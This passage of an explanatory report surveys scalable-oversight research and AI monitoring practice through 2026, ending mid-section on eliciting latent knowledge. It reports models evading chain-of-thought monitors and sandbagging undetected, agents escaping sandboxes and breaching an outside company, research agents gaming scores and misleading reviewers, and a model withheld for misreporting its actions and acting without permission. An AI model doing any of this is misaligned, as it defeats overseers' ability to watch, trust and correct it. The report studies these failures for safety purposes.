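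All of these training experiments used questions with known answers, because researchers needed the answers to measure whether the models were becoming more accurate or just more convincing. In mathematics, a critic can also point to definite errors. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling sound reasoning from persuasive reasoning when questions involve values or have no clear answer.

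## Do AI critics and weak supervisors keep up with stronger models in experiments?

AI assistants help people find mistakes they would otherwise miss, and larger models have generally made better assistants. But the sixth claim requires assistance to improve as fast as the systems people oversee with it. In experiments, oversight usually gets worse as the gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen model widens. How well oversight works therefore depends heavily on the kind of task and on whether developers can keep each gap small.

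### Critics that describe flaws in words

A critic can extend what people are able to judge, because confirming a flaw is often easier than finding it.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise particular aspects of a text and to criticise such summaries. They then asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary, sometimes showing them up to eight criticisms written by the model. With this help, people found about 50% more flaws.

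Some of the extra flaws could have been false alarms that people accepted because a model had suggested them. To check, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Other people found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% of the time without it. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so the help was not just producing more false alarms.

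Larger models also wrote better summaries, which made the remaining flaws harder to find. People found nothing to criticise in less than 15% of the weakest model's summaries but in more than 30% of the strongest model's. Even so, the larger models were better at finding flaws in their own work. This supports the sixth claim, but the trend was less clear on artificial tasks such as addition and alphabetising, and Saunders and colleagues did not know whether it would hold after reinforcement learning. When Kenton and colleagues later trained a critic with reinforcement learning, it learned to criticise correct solutions as well as faulty ones.

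A critic may also detect that an answer is bad without saying why. To measure this, the researchers had the model write two answers to the same question, then compared two ways of picking the better one. The first used the model's estimate of whether each answer contained a flaw. The second used the flaws it described, with people judging how serious they were. If the first method picks better answers, the model can detect some problems that its criticisms don't convey.

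The first method did pick better summaries, and its advantage was about the same for small and large models. On the artificial tasks, the first method was better for logic puzzles, while the second was better for addition and reading comprehension. Some of the gap on summaries may come from knowledge that wouldn't help an overseer. For example, a model could recognise the writing style of someone whose summaries were often poor without noticing a specific mistake. But the result suggests that making models larger won't, by itself, get them to explain everything they can detect.

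### A critic for computer code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) tested critics on more realistic work, the code that ChatGPT writes for users. Its critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4 model trained with RLHF.

Training a critic with human feedback is hard because people who can't find a bug can't tell whether the critic missed it. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them. They asked the contractors to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several reviews of the altered code, knowing at least one bug that a good review should mention.

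CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers were contractors from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT's training. They had typically programmed in Python for five years and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' lower scores mainly to shorter reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular software libraries and to the difficulty of the bugs. They note that some people could surely beat the model.

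On code with natural errors, people preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63% of the time. This test used only errors that a human rater had already noticed, so it could not show whether CriticGPT finds natural errors that people miss.

CriticGPT also invented bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. People who edited its comments wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, and included fewer invented problems than CriticGPT alone. But they caught no more real bugs than CriticGPT did, so they were mainly useful for deleting its mistakes.

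McAleese and colleagues estimated that an ordinary ChatGPT model would need about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to catch as many inserted bugs as the specially trained critic. This rough extrapolation suggests that special training can make a critic much better at checking than its general ability would imply. A critic might therefore keep up with a more capable model on a particular kind of work.

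CriticGPT was also useful outside programming. The researchers ran it on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a person who checked the answer agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critic, a second rater judged "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. These figures are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and its comments may have influenced the people who checked them.

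The programs were short and usually lacked the connections between files that make real software hard to review. The researchers also did not train a new model on the improved reviews. They assumed that catching more bugs would produce a better model, but noted that a critic's consistent mistakes could make the training worse.

### Non-experts with AI help

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, a way to test whether people can oversee a model that knows more than they do. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get good answers out of the model without expert help, and the researchers compare the results with what experts can do.

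Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simple version of scalable oversight at Anthropic. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model. Some questions came from specialised exams. Others were about stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and participants had only five minutes for these.

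| Who answered | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, answers combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model closed 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on the exam questions, and 63% on the stories. Participants learned to trust the model's facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each possible answer in a new conversation so that an earlier mistake would not influence the next reply. For the stories, they asked for quotations they could look up.

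The study shows that such help is possible, but it probably overstates how well the method would work without known answers. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked. Each task had only four participants, because the researchers had excluded a fifth who did very well without help. People were also often confidently wrong, and even when the combined answer had the highest possible confidence, it was correct 81% of the time on exam questions and 88% on stories.

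More recent studies have found it harder to benefit from human judgement. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) studied people fact-checking AI output. Combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence worked better than using either alone, and an AI assistant made people more accurate. But people relied on the assistant too much when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence. Showing them only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

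*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) explains that combining human and AI judgements can help only if people and AI make different mistakes and there is some way to exploit the difference. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. Even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would therefore have raised the AI's accuracy by only 8.9 percentage points, and the combination the researchers tried raised it by 0.4 points.

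That is far less than the roughly ten-point gain over the model alone that Bowman and colleagues found. The comparison is imperfect because their participants could question the model, while the 2026 result comes from combining separate judgements. Still, an average person's opinion helps less when the AI is already more accurate, unless the person knows something the AI doesn't.

### Reviewing a single model's answer

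People usually have one model's answer and no opposing debater. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) ask when a person can safely accept such an answer after questioning the model and checking selected details.

Their example is a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. The organiser picks one of the schedule's requirements at random, such as a speaker's availability, and checks it against fixed records. If there are J requirements and at least one is violated, each check has at least a 1 in J chance of finding a violation, however persuasive the model is. The organiser repeats this, rejecting the schedule if any check fails and accepting it after enough checks succeed.

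More checks make it harder for a false claim to get through, but they also give the person more chances to reject a true one. Suppose each check exposes a false claim half the time, and the person wrongly rejects a true claim on 2% of checks. After five checks, a false claim has about a 3% chance of surviving and a true one about a 90% chance. After ten, the chances are about 0.1% and 82%. Smaller checks help if they make human mistakes rare enough to compensate for the larger number of checks.

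For tasks like this, the reviewer does not have to become more capable as the model does, because the bound on false acceptance holds for any strategy the model uses. The bound requires checks with a known chance of exposing an error, so asking the model to clarify its reasoning doesn't count. Such checks are possible for schedules and some mathematics, but nobody knows how to provide them for a recommendation on economic policy.

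Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one model answered difficult exam questions and a second model reviewed the answers. Answers that the reviewer accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. When the researchers instructed the first model to defend wrong answers, the reviewer rejected most of them. No people took part, so the simulations are weak evidence of how reliably a person would review the answers.

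### Training strong models on weak labels

Another approach is to accept that supervision will contain mistakes and hope that the stronger model learns what the supervisor meant. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They used a small model in place of the human supervisor and trained a larger model on the small model's labels. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the larger model does better than its supervisor.

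This is possible because the labels only have to show the larger model which of its existing abilities to use, which is also why RLHF needs so little feedback.

The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

(strong model trained on weak labels − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

The strong ceiling is the score of the same large model trained on correct labels. If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the strong model trained on its labels scores 72%, and the ceiling is 80%, the gap recovered is (72 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.6. A value of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

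Recovery varied widely between tasks:

- On 22 sets of language questions, it was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest models.
- On chess puzzles, it was near zero with the weakest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when the two models were close in size.
- On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, it was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2.

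The poor result on preferences matters particularly because reward models do this task in RLHF. When the gap between models was large, the stronger model's accuracy often rose and then fell as it learned to copy the supervisor's errors. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have helped, but finding the peak required the correct answers.

Burns and colleagues improved the language results by rewarding the strong model for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest model, this raised median recovery from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The method did not help in every setting, and it would be risky if the strong model were confident about something false.

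These experiments may also be easier than overseeing superhuman AI. The models were trained on a lot of text by people who could already do the tasks, but nobody has written examples of superhuman work. Future models may also imitate human errors more easily than these models imitated a smaller model's errors.

Later work has not removed the problem. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from theory and experiments that the main limits are the weak model's quality and the strong model's tendency to fit the weak model's labels too closely. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), models improved more when the supervisor was closer to them in size. This doesn't always hold, since recovery on Burns's language tasks increased with the size of the strong model.

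Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports the most impressive result. Two human researchers spent seven days refining four existing methods on a pair of small Qwen models and recovered 0.23 of the gap on a chat dataset. Copies of Claude then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 0.97 for about $18,000. If AI can improve oversight methods this cheaply, AI-assisted oversight might keep up with stronger models partly because AI does the research.

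But the gains "vanished in production", according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. The copies could use an evaluation server throughout, so they may have found a method that suited those two models and that dataset. The 0.97 result therefore supports the claim that AI can do this kind of research more than the claim that weak supervision now works.

### How success changes with the capability gap

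Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested the sixth claim most directly in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to catch or stop the other, and measured how each side's skill changed with the models' general ability.

Engels and colleagues used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseen model's rating in a game is d points higher than the overseer's, the overseer's chance of winning is

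1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Equal ratings give a 50% chance of success, and a 400-point disadvantage gives about 9%. The researchers measured general ability separately, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They then estimated the overseer's chance of success against a model rated 400 points higher in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | What happens as models become more capable | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
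|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find a hidden opponent through group discussion | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the correct side | Judges improve, debaters' ratings stay level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault hidden in a program | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Overseers improve, attackers stay about level | 9.4% |

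Oversight generally succeeded less often as the gap between the overseer and the stronger model widened. The result for debate looks better than it is, because a judge guessing at random is right half the time. In the other three games, the overseer would fail in at least 86% of cases.

The trends are more encouraging than the success rates, since overseers improved faster than their opponents in three of the four games. The exception was Backdoor Code, where stronger models were more likely to write a working backdoor. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect, though, so the attackers' advantage might stop growing once nearly all their backdoors work.

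The games also only roughly resemble real oversight. The researchers told the models to deceive, so the results may not apply to a model that learned deception during training. In Wargames, another model decided whether the escape succeeded, and describing a clever escape is much easier than carrying one out. Chatbot Arena ratings reflect what people like in an answer as well as how capable the model is.

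### Does steady progress keep the gap small enough?

If capability advances without large jumps, developers can use each trusted model to oversee the next, slightly stronger one. Burns and colleagues tried this on chess by training two intermediate models. Recovery improved, especially for the largest models. The method helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on predicting human preferences.

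Engels and colleagues' theory explains when small steps should help. The table applies their formula to a total gap of 400 points, assuming that both sides' skill rises point for point with general ability. The overseer's advantage is its lead in the game over an opponent of equal general ability. Every step has to succeed.

| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
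|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

Smaller steps help only if the overseer has an advantage over an equally capable opponent. Without that advantage, each additional step adds another chance to fail. On some tasks the overseer has an advantage because checking is easier than deceiving, and special training such as CriticGPT's may increase it.

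Even with a large advantage, the chance of at least one failure grows with each step. With an 800-point advantage and steps of 200 points, each step fails about 3% of the time, so ten steps have about a 27% chance of at least one failure. This assumes that failures are independent and that nobody can repair them. In practice, people might notice a problem and go back to an earlier model, but several generations of overseers could also share a blind spot.

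Steady progress also keeps the gap small only between successive models. People don't improve with each new model, so the gap between them and their AI assistants keeps growing. People working with CriticGPT could still remove the bugs it invented from its critiques of short programs, but that will become harder as programs get longer and bugs more obscure.

On the evidence so far, AI assistance could plausibly keep up with stronger models at finding errors that someone can confirm, such as a bug in a program or a conflict in a schedule. There is much less reason to expect it to keep up at judging what people want, because weak supervision recovered the least performance on human preferences, and adding intermediate models made no difference there.

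## How much have developers come to rely on AI for oversight by 2026?

AI systems now do much of the routine checking of other AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic, and people mostly deal with the problems those systems flag. This is roughly the arrangement that Christiano and his colleagues hoped for in 2018. The sixth claim also requires AI assistance to improve as fast as the systems it helps people oversee. Assistance has kept up with the amount of work AI produces and has become good at fixing failures that developers can measure. But OpenAI says its flagship model is harder to monitor than the one before it, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts.

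Most of this evidence comes from the developers, who decide what to publish and want to appear careful. Outsiders have checked only parts of it.

### Where AI does the checking

Developers first used AI judges in training, where models have graded other models' outputs since at least 2022. OpenAI now also suggests using agents alongside manual review to clean up training data, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

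Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an automated Claude reviewer that checks proposed changes to the company's code for bugs and security flaws before they are merged. Anthropic also uses Claude to judge whether Claude's own coding sessions succeeded, and its figure of 76% success on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026 comes from those judgements.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI used automated attackers to look for ways around the model's safety training, and people inside and outside the company also tested it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that staff could not use Astra until it passed an alignment evaluation.

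The largest job is watching models while they work. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes several layers:

1. Simple classifiers look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity.
2. Reviewer models read the model's written reasoning and its use of tools.
3. Investigative agents go through the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to step in.
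4. A person examines the alert and can stop the work.

OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). That is manageable, and the proportion should hold as models do more work, unless stronger models need stronger monitors. By November, OpenAI was monitoring every internal use of its frontier models that involved tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

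OpenAI tested the system on records from July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their restricted environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This was an easy test because OpenAI had expanded the monitoring after studying that incident. A live case from September is better evidence. When a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

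OpenAI ran a similar replay on a small set of internal sessions in which a model built for long tasks had misbehaved. OpenAI says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones, though the company did the counting and rated the severity itself.

### AI as a safety researcher

AI can also help with oversight by doing safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known failures to fix, including deception, flattery, invented claims and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Two of the three researchers were at Anthropic.

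For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour and received a score. It then tried again, with access to what the other agents had learned. The rules barred agents from using the test questions or having the small model copy a stronger one.

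A method's score on each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, similar to the measure used for weak-to-strong generalization. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests with a geometric mean, so a method that made no improvement on even one test scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

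The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top-scoring methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never worked on, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In an automated audit that tested the models in difficult conversations, the improvement held for almost every failure.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours on each of 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. The agents found a method that beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average.

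Chen and colleagues rightly don't treat this as a direct comparison. People submitted a design without seeing how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and picking the best of many attempts favours lucky scores. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. A researcher who saw such a result would have changed the design and tried again. The participants also may not have been the strongest in the field, since researchers at leading companies have more time and resources.

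The cost difference is harder to dismiss, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and the researchers received $150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose what to measure, agents search for promising fixes, and people refine what the agents find.

A monitoring system found 39 cases of cheating by the agents among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents built training data that imitated the tests or tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans. None of these attempts became a reported method. But Claude Opus 4.8 was the researcher, the code reviewer and the final judge of suspected cheating, so the 2.4% includes only cheating that the same model recognised.

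A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closest to the 2018 plan of using each model to help with the next. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on the automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training. The best attempt used only about 2,400 examples.

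The two models are two points apart on Epoch's index, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate, so this is the kind of small step that continuous progress makes possible. The result is encouraging, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was working to improve the same audit used to measure its success.

All of these results depend on having a way to measure the failure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens without one. Geoffrey Irving, who helped propose debate in 2018, is a co-author. The paper examines a plan in which each AI agent helps people align its successor, and identifies three ways the plan could fail. The agent could sabotage the research. The research could fail to find a solution, in which case people would at least know they had failed. Or the research could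 look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then trust a successor they had failed to align, even though nobody had tried to deceive them.

Chen and colleagues raise a related concern about speed. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each test took half an hour. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, and each attempt to fix those would take far longer. Safety research could then keep advancing but fall behind capability research, where feedback is easier to get. If so, the sixth claim would fail even if AI assistance improved every year.

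### More code than people can review

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In January, a company spokesperson had put the share at 70% to 90%, Fortune (2026) reported. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. These are all Anthropic's own figures, and it warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But the number of lines is a better measure of how much there is to review than of productivity.

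Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Its automated reviewer helps with this, and in a retrospective test it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Anthropic's existing checks had missed all of those bugs.

The best independent evidence comes from a business software company that is not an AI developer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes there between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. They reached that target in the tenth month, by which time the company attributed about 90% of changes to AI.

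The total number of changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Reviewing changed as follows.

| Share of changes that received | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

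Because the total number of changes grew so much, people still reviewed about 2.4 times as many as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout and roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. People seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention, and nearly all the extra work went to AI reviewers or quick approvals.

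This did not obviously make the software worse. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that such measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. In experiments, AI reviewers have also found more planted bugs than human reviewers, so more AI review might even help.

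The study's evidence on the sixth claim is mixed. AI review grew fast enough to cover the large volume of AI-written code, which human review could not have done. But coverage is little evidence that the reviews were good enough, and the company was losing its main way of finding out, since people were closely checking a smaller share of the code. The company also had many new projects and generous budgets for AI tools, so its experience may not be typical.

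### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Monitoring depends heavily on models revealing what they intend to do in their written reasoning, often called a chain of thought. If a model writes that it is going to cheat, even a much weaker monitor can catch it. Researchers knew this advantage might not last, and in 2025 several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo reported.

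GPT-6 Astra's model card reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack. OpenAI says Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, which suggests that it can evade monitoring mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

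These results come mostly from tests in which people instructed Astra to evade the monitors, so they show its ability to evade them rather than its tendency to do so. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol did.

The two findings are hard to interpret together, because fewer flags can mean better behaviour or worse detection. If a monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 45% of Astra's, it would flag Astra half as often even if both models misbehaved equally often. The actual drop in detection is probably much smaller in ordinary work, where nobody has told the model to hide anything and its actions remain visible, so at least some of the improvement is likely to be real. But a low number of flags becomes weaker evidence of good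 behaviour as monitoring gets worse.

Developers can help protect this kind of oversight by hiding a model's reasoning from automated graders during training, as OpenAI's guidelines say they should, according to The Indian Express. If graders marked down reasoning that looked bad, a model could learn to leave it out and misbehave anyway. Developers therefore have to give up a useful training signal to keep the reasoning informative for monitors.

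In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company's layers of AI monitors could not have revealed the flaw, because they would never have seen the missing actions.

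### Pauses, a withheld model and safety cases

Agents at several AI laboratories acted outside their authorised scope in 2026, and OpenAI responded to its own incidents by pausing some of its work. In August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. It also paused many tasks involving Astra until it had moved them to more secure systems. After the September escape, it again paused training of its most capable models, and it resumed that training on 1 October without internet access.

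AI helped with the repairs. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and OpenAI then fixed them. Testing containment takes the same skills as escaping it, so this kind of help should improve as models do.

OpenAI also cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and more prone to press ahead with tasks without asking permission. Developers therefore can't assume that the successor to a trustworthy model will be as well aligned. In this case, testing revealed the problem before release.

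In late September, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. Training would also stop automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing its model releases.

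### Did gradual progress leave time to correct mistakes?

Christiano argued in 2018 that a gradual takeoff would give people some time to try approaches to safety. The events of 2026 partly support him. The agents that escaped were capable enough to do damage but not to prevent people from stopping them, and OpenAI used what it learned to protect later systems. If the first agent to escape had been far more capable than anything before it, OpenAI might not have had the chance to do this.

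However, people found some of the problems only after harm had occurred. The monitoring that would have caught the July attack within half an hour did not cover the relevant work until after the attack. OpenAI then reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, The Straits Times reported in October. Gradual progress produces small warnings, but developers have to look for them, and these had evidently been accumulating for some time before anyone did.

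Detection seems to have come earlier with each case. OpenAI stopped the July attack after the breach, spotted the September escape within minutes and rejected GPT-6.1 Astra before release. This pattern is encouraging, but there are only three cases, and the last involved a different kind of problem from the first two.

Corrections also take time that developers may not always have. At the current pace, a developer that pauses for two weeks falls only slightly behind. If AI made research ten times faster, competitors who kept going could make as much progress in those two weeks as they now make in nearly five months. OpenAI already says that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any security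 incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

The same report describes a proposal by Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it became far more capable than people can understand. Companies would have to prove that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the limits could rise as confidence in safety methods grew. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can monitor the model, because it has found that more capable models are harder to monitor.

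The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the main yardstick. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published.

Still, the idea departs significantly from the sixth claim. In 2018, Christiano and his colleagues at OpenAI hoped that oversight would improve along with capability. The company's leaders now propose to hold capability back until oversight catches up, which would make sense only if they doubted that oversight would keep pace on its own.

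## Why did the Alignment Research Center turn to eliciting latent knowledge?

Christiano wanted an oversight method that would work however capable AI became, and he could describe situations in which amplification and debate would fail. No experiment had shown them failing in practice. He had held these doubts since early 2018, before the papers on the two methods came out.

Christiano worked on OpenAI's safety team until January 2021 and has run the Alignment Research Center (ARC) since March of that year, as he writes in *AI alignment*. He introduced the nonprofit in April in *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021). In December, ARC published a long report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report what it knows even when the overseer can't check the answer.

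### The vault and its cameras

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with the example of an AI that operates a vault's many sensors and devices to protect a diamond. The AI's main part is a predictor, which takes the current camera view and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A second model learns to imitate people's judgements of which predicted videos look good, and the AI searches for the actions whose predicted video scores highest.

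Some of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a thief, while another lets the thief leave with the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. Both produce the same video, so people rate them equally. Extra cameras might help for a while, but people would then be installing them to protect the diamond from their own AI.

The predictor, however, has to treat the two cases differently. If it correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond because of the picture, something in its calculation must represent the picture, and that is the latent knowledge. Christiano and colleagues informally say that a model has such knowledge when some feature of its computation tracks a fact about the world and improves its predictions, but they have no formal definition.

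ARC's aim was to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The obvious method is to train it on questions that people can answer with confidence and hope that it also answers harder ones honestly. But two very different reporters would do equally well in that training:

- The **direct translator** converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
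- The **human simulator** takes only the video and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

The translator and the simulator disagree only when something fools people. The translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe. Mistakes in the training data favour the simulator because it matches the wrong labels too. If people mislabel 10 of 10,000 examples, the simulator matches all 10,000 labels and the translator matches 9,990.

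### Why better-assisted overseers do not remove the problem

Amplification and debate should make people harder to fool. Christiano and colleagues asked whether that would be enough, even if both methods worked as well as anyone could hope and the assistants honestly told people everything they could.

The Alignment Research Center began with an easier improvement, in which a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator knows which one they used, while an observer may think of three others and conclude that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets some answers wrong. But a reporter that imitates a thorough observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses, gets those answers right without being honest.

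The next improvement is to have AI assistants teach people new things. The simulator then imitates a better-informed person and fails only when the AI exploits something this person still hasn't learned. For example, the AI might use an effect in transistors that corrupts a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless.

Even with very capable assistants, people could miss some of what the predictor has learned, because training adjusts the predictor's numbers until its predictions improve and never has to produce an explanation. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could explain why each protein folds as it does. The explaining system could well cost much more to train.

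*My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) applies the same argument to the 2018 proposals. Finding a good model of the world may take far more computation than the finished AI does at once, and may produce too many intermediate results for the AI to memorise. If so, nobody can divide the work into pieces for an assistant or a debater.

ARC wanted a method that needed only slightly more computation than ordinary training. Developers could instead spend more on assistants, or refuse to use knowledge that nobody can explain, but ARC did not count either as a solution because a competitor could then build the unsafe system more cheaply.

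Christiano and colleagues also considered imitative generalization, a proposal to search for the changes to people's understanding that would let them best predict the videos. In the worst case, the best understanding might not include familiar ideas such as "diamond". People would then have excellent predictions but still need a way to translate them into familiar terms. Christiano and colleagues called this problem ontology identification and made it their main target.

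This argument challenges the sixth claim, because AI assistance would have to keep up with everything a model learns, including patterns the model can use but nobody can put into an argument.

### Two attempts to single out the honest reporter

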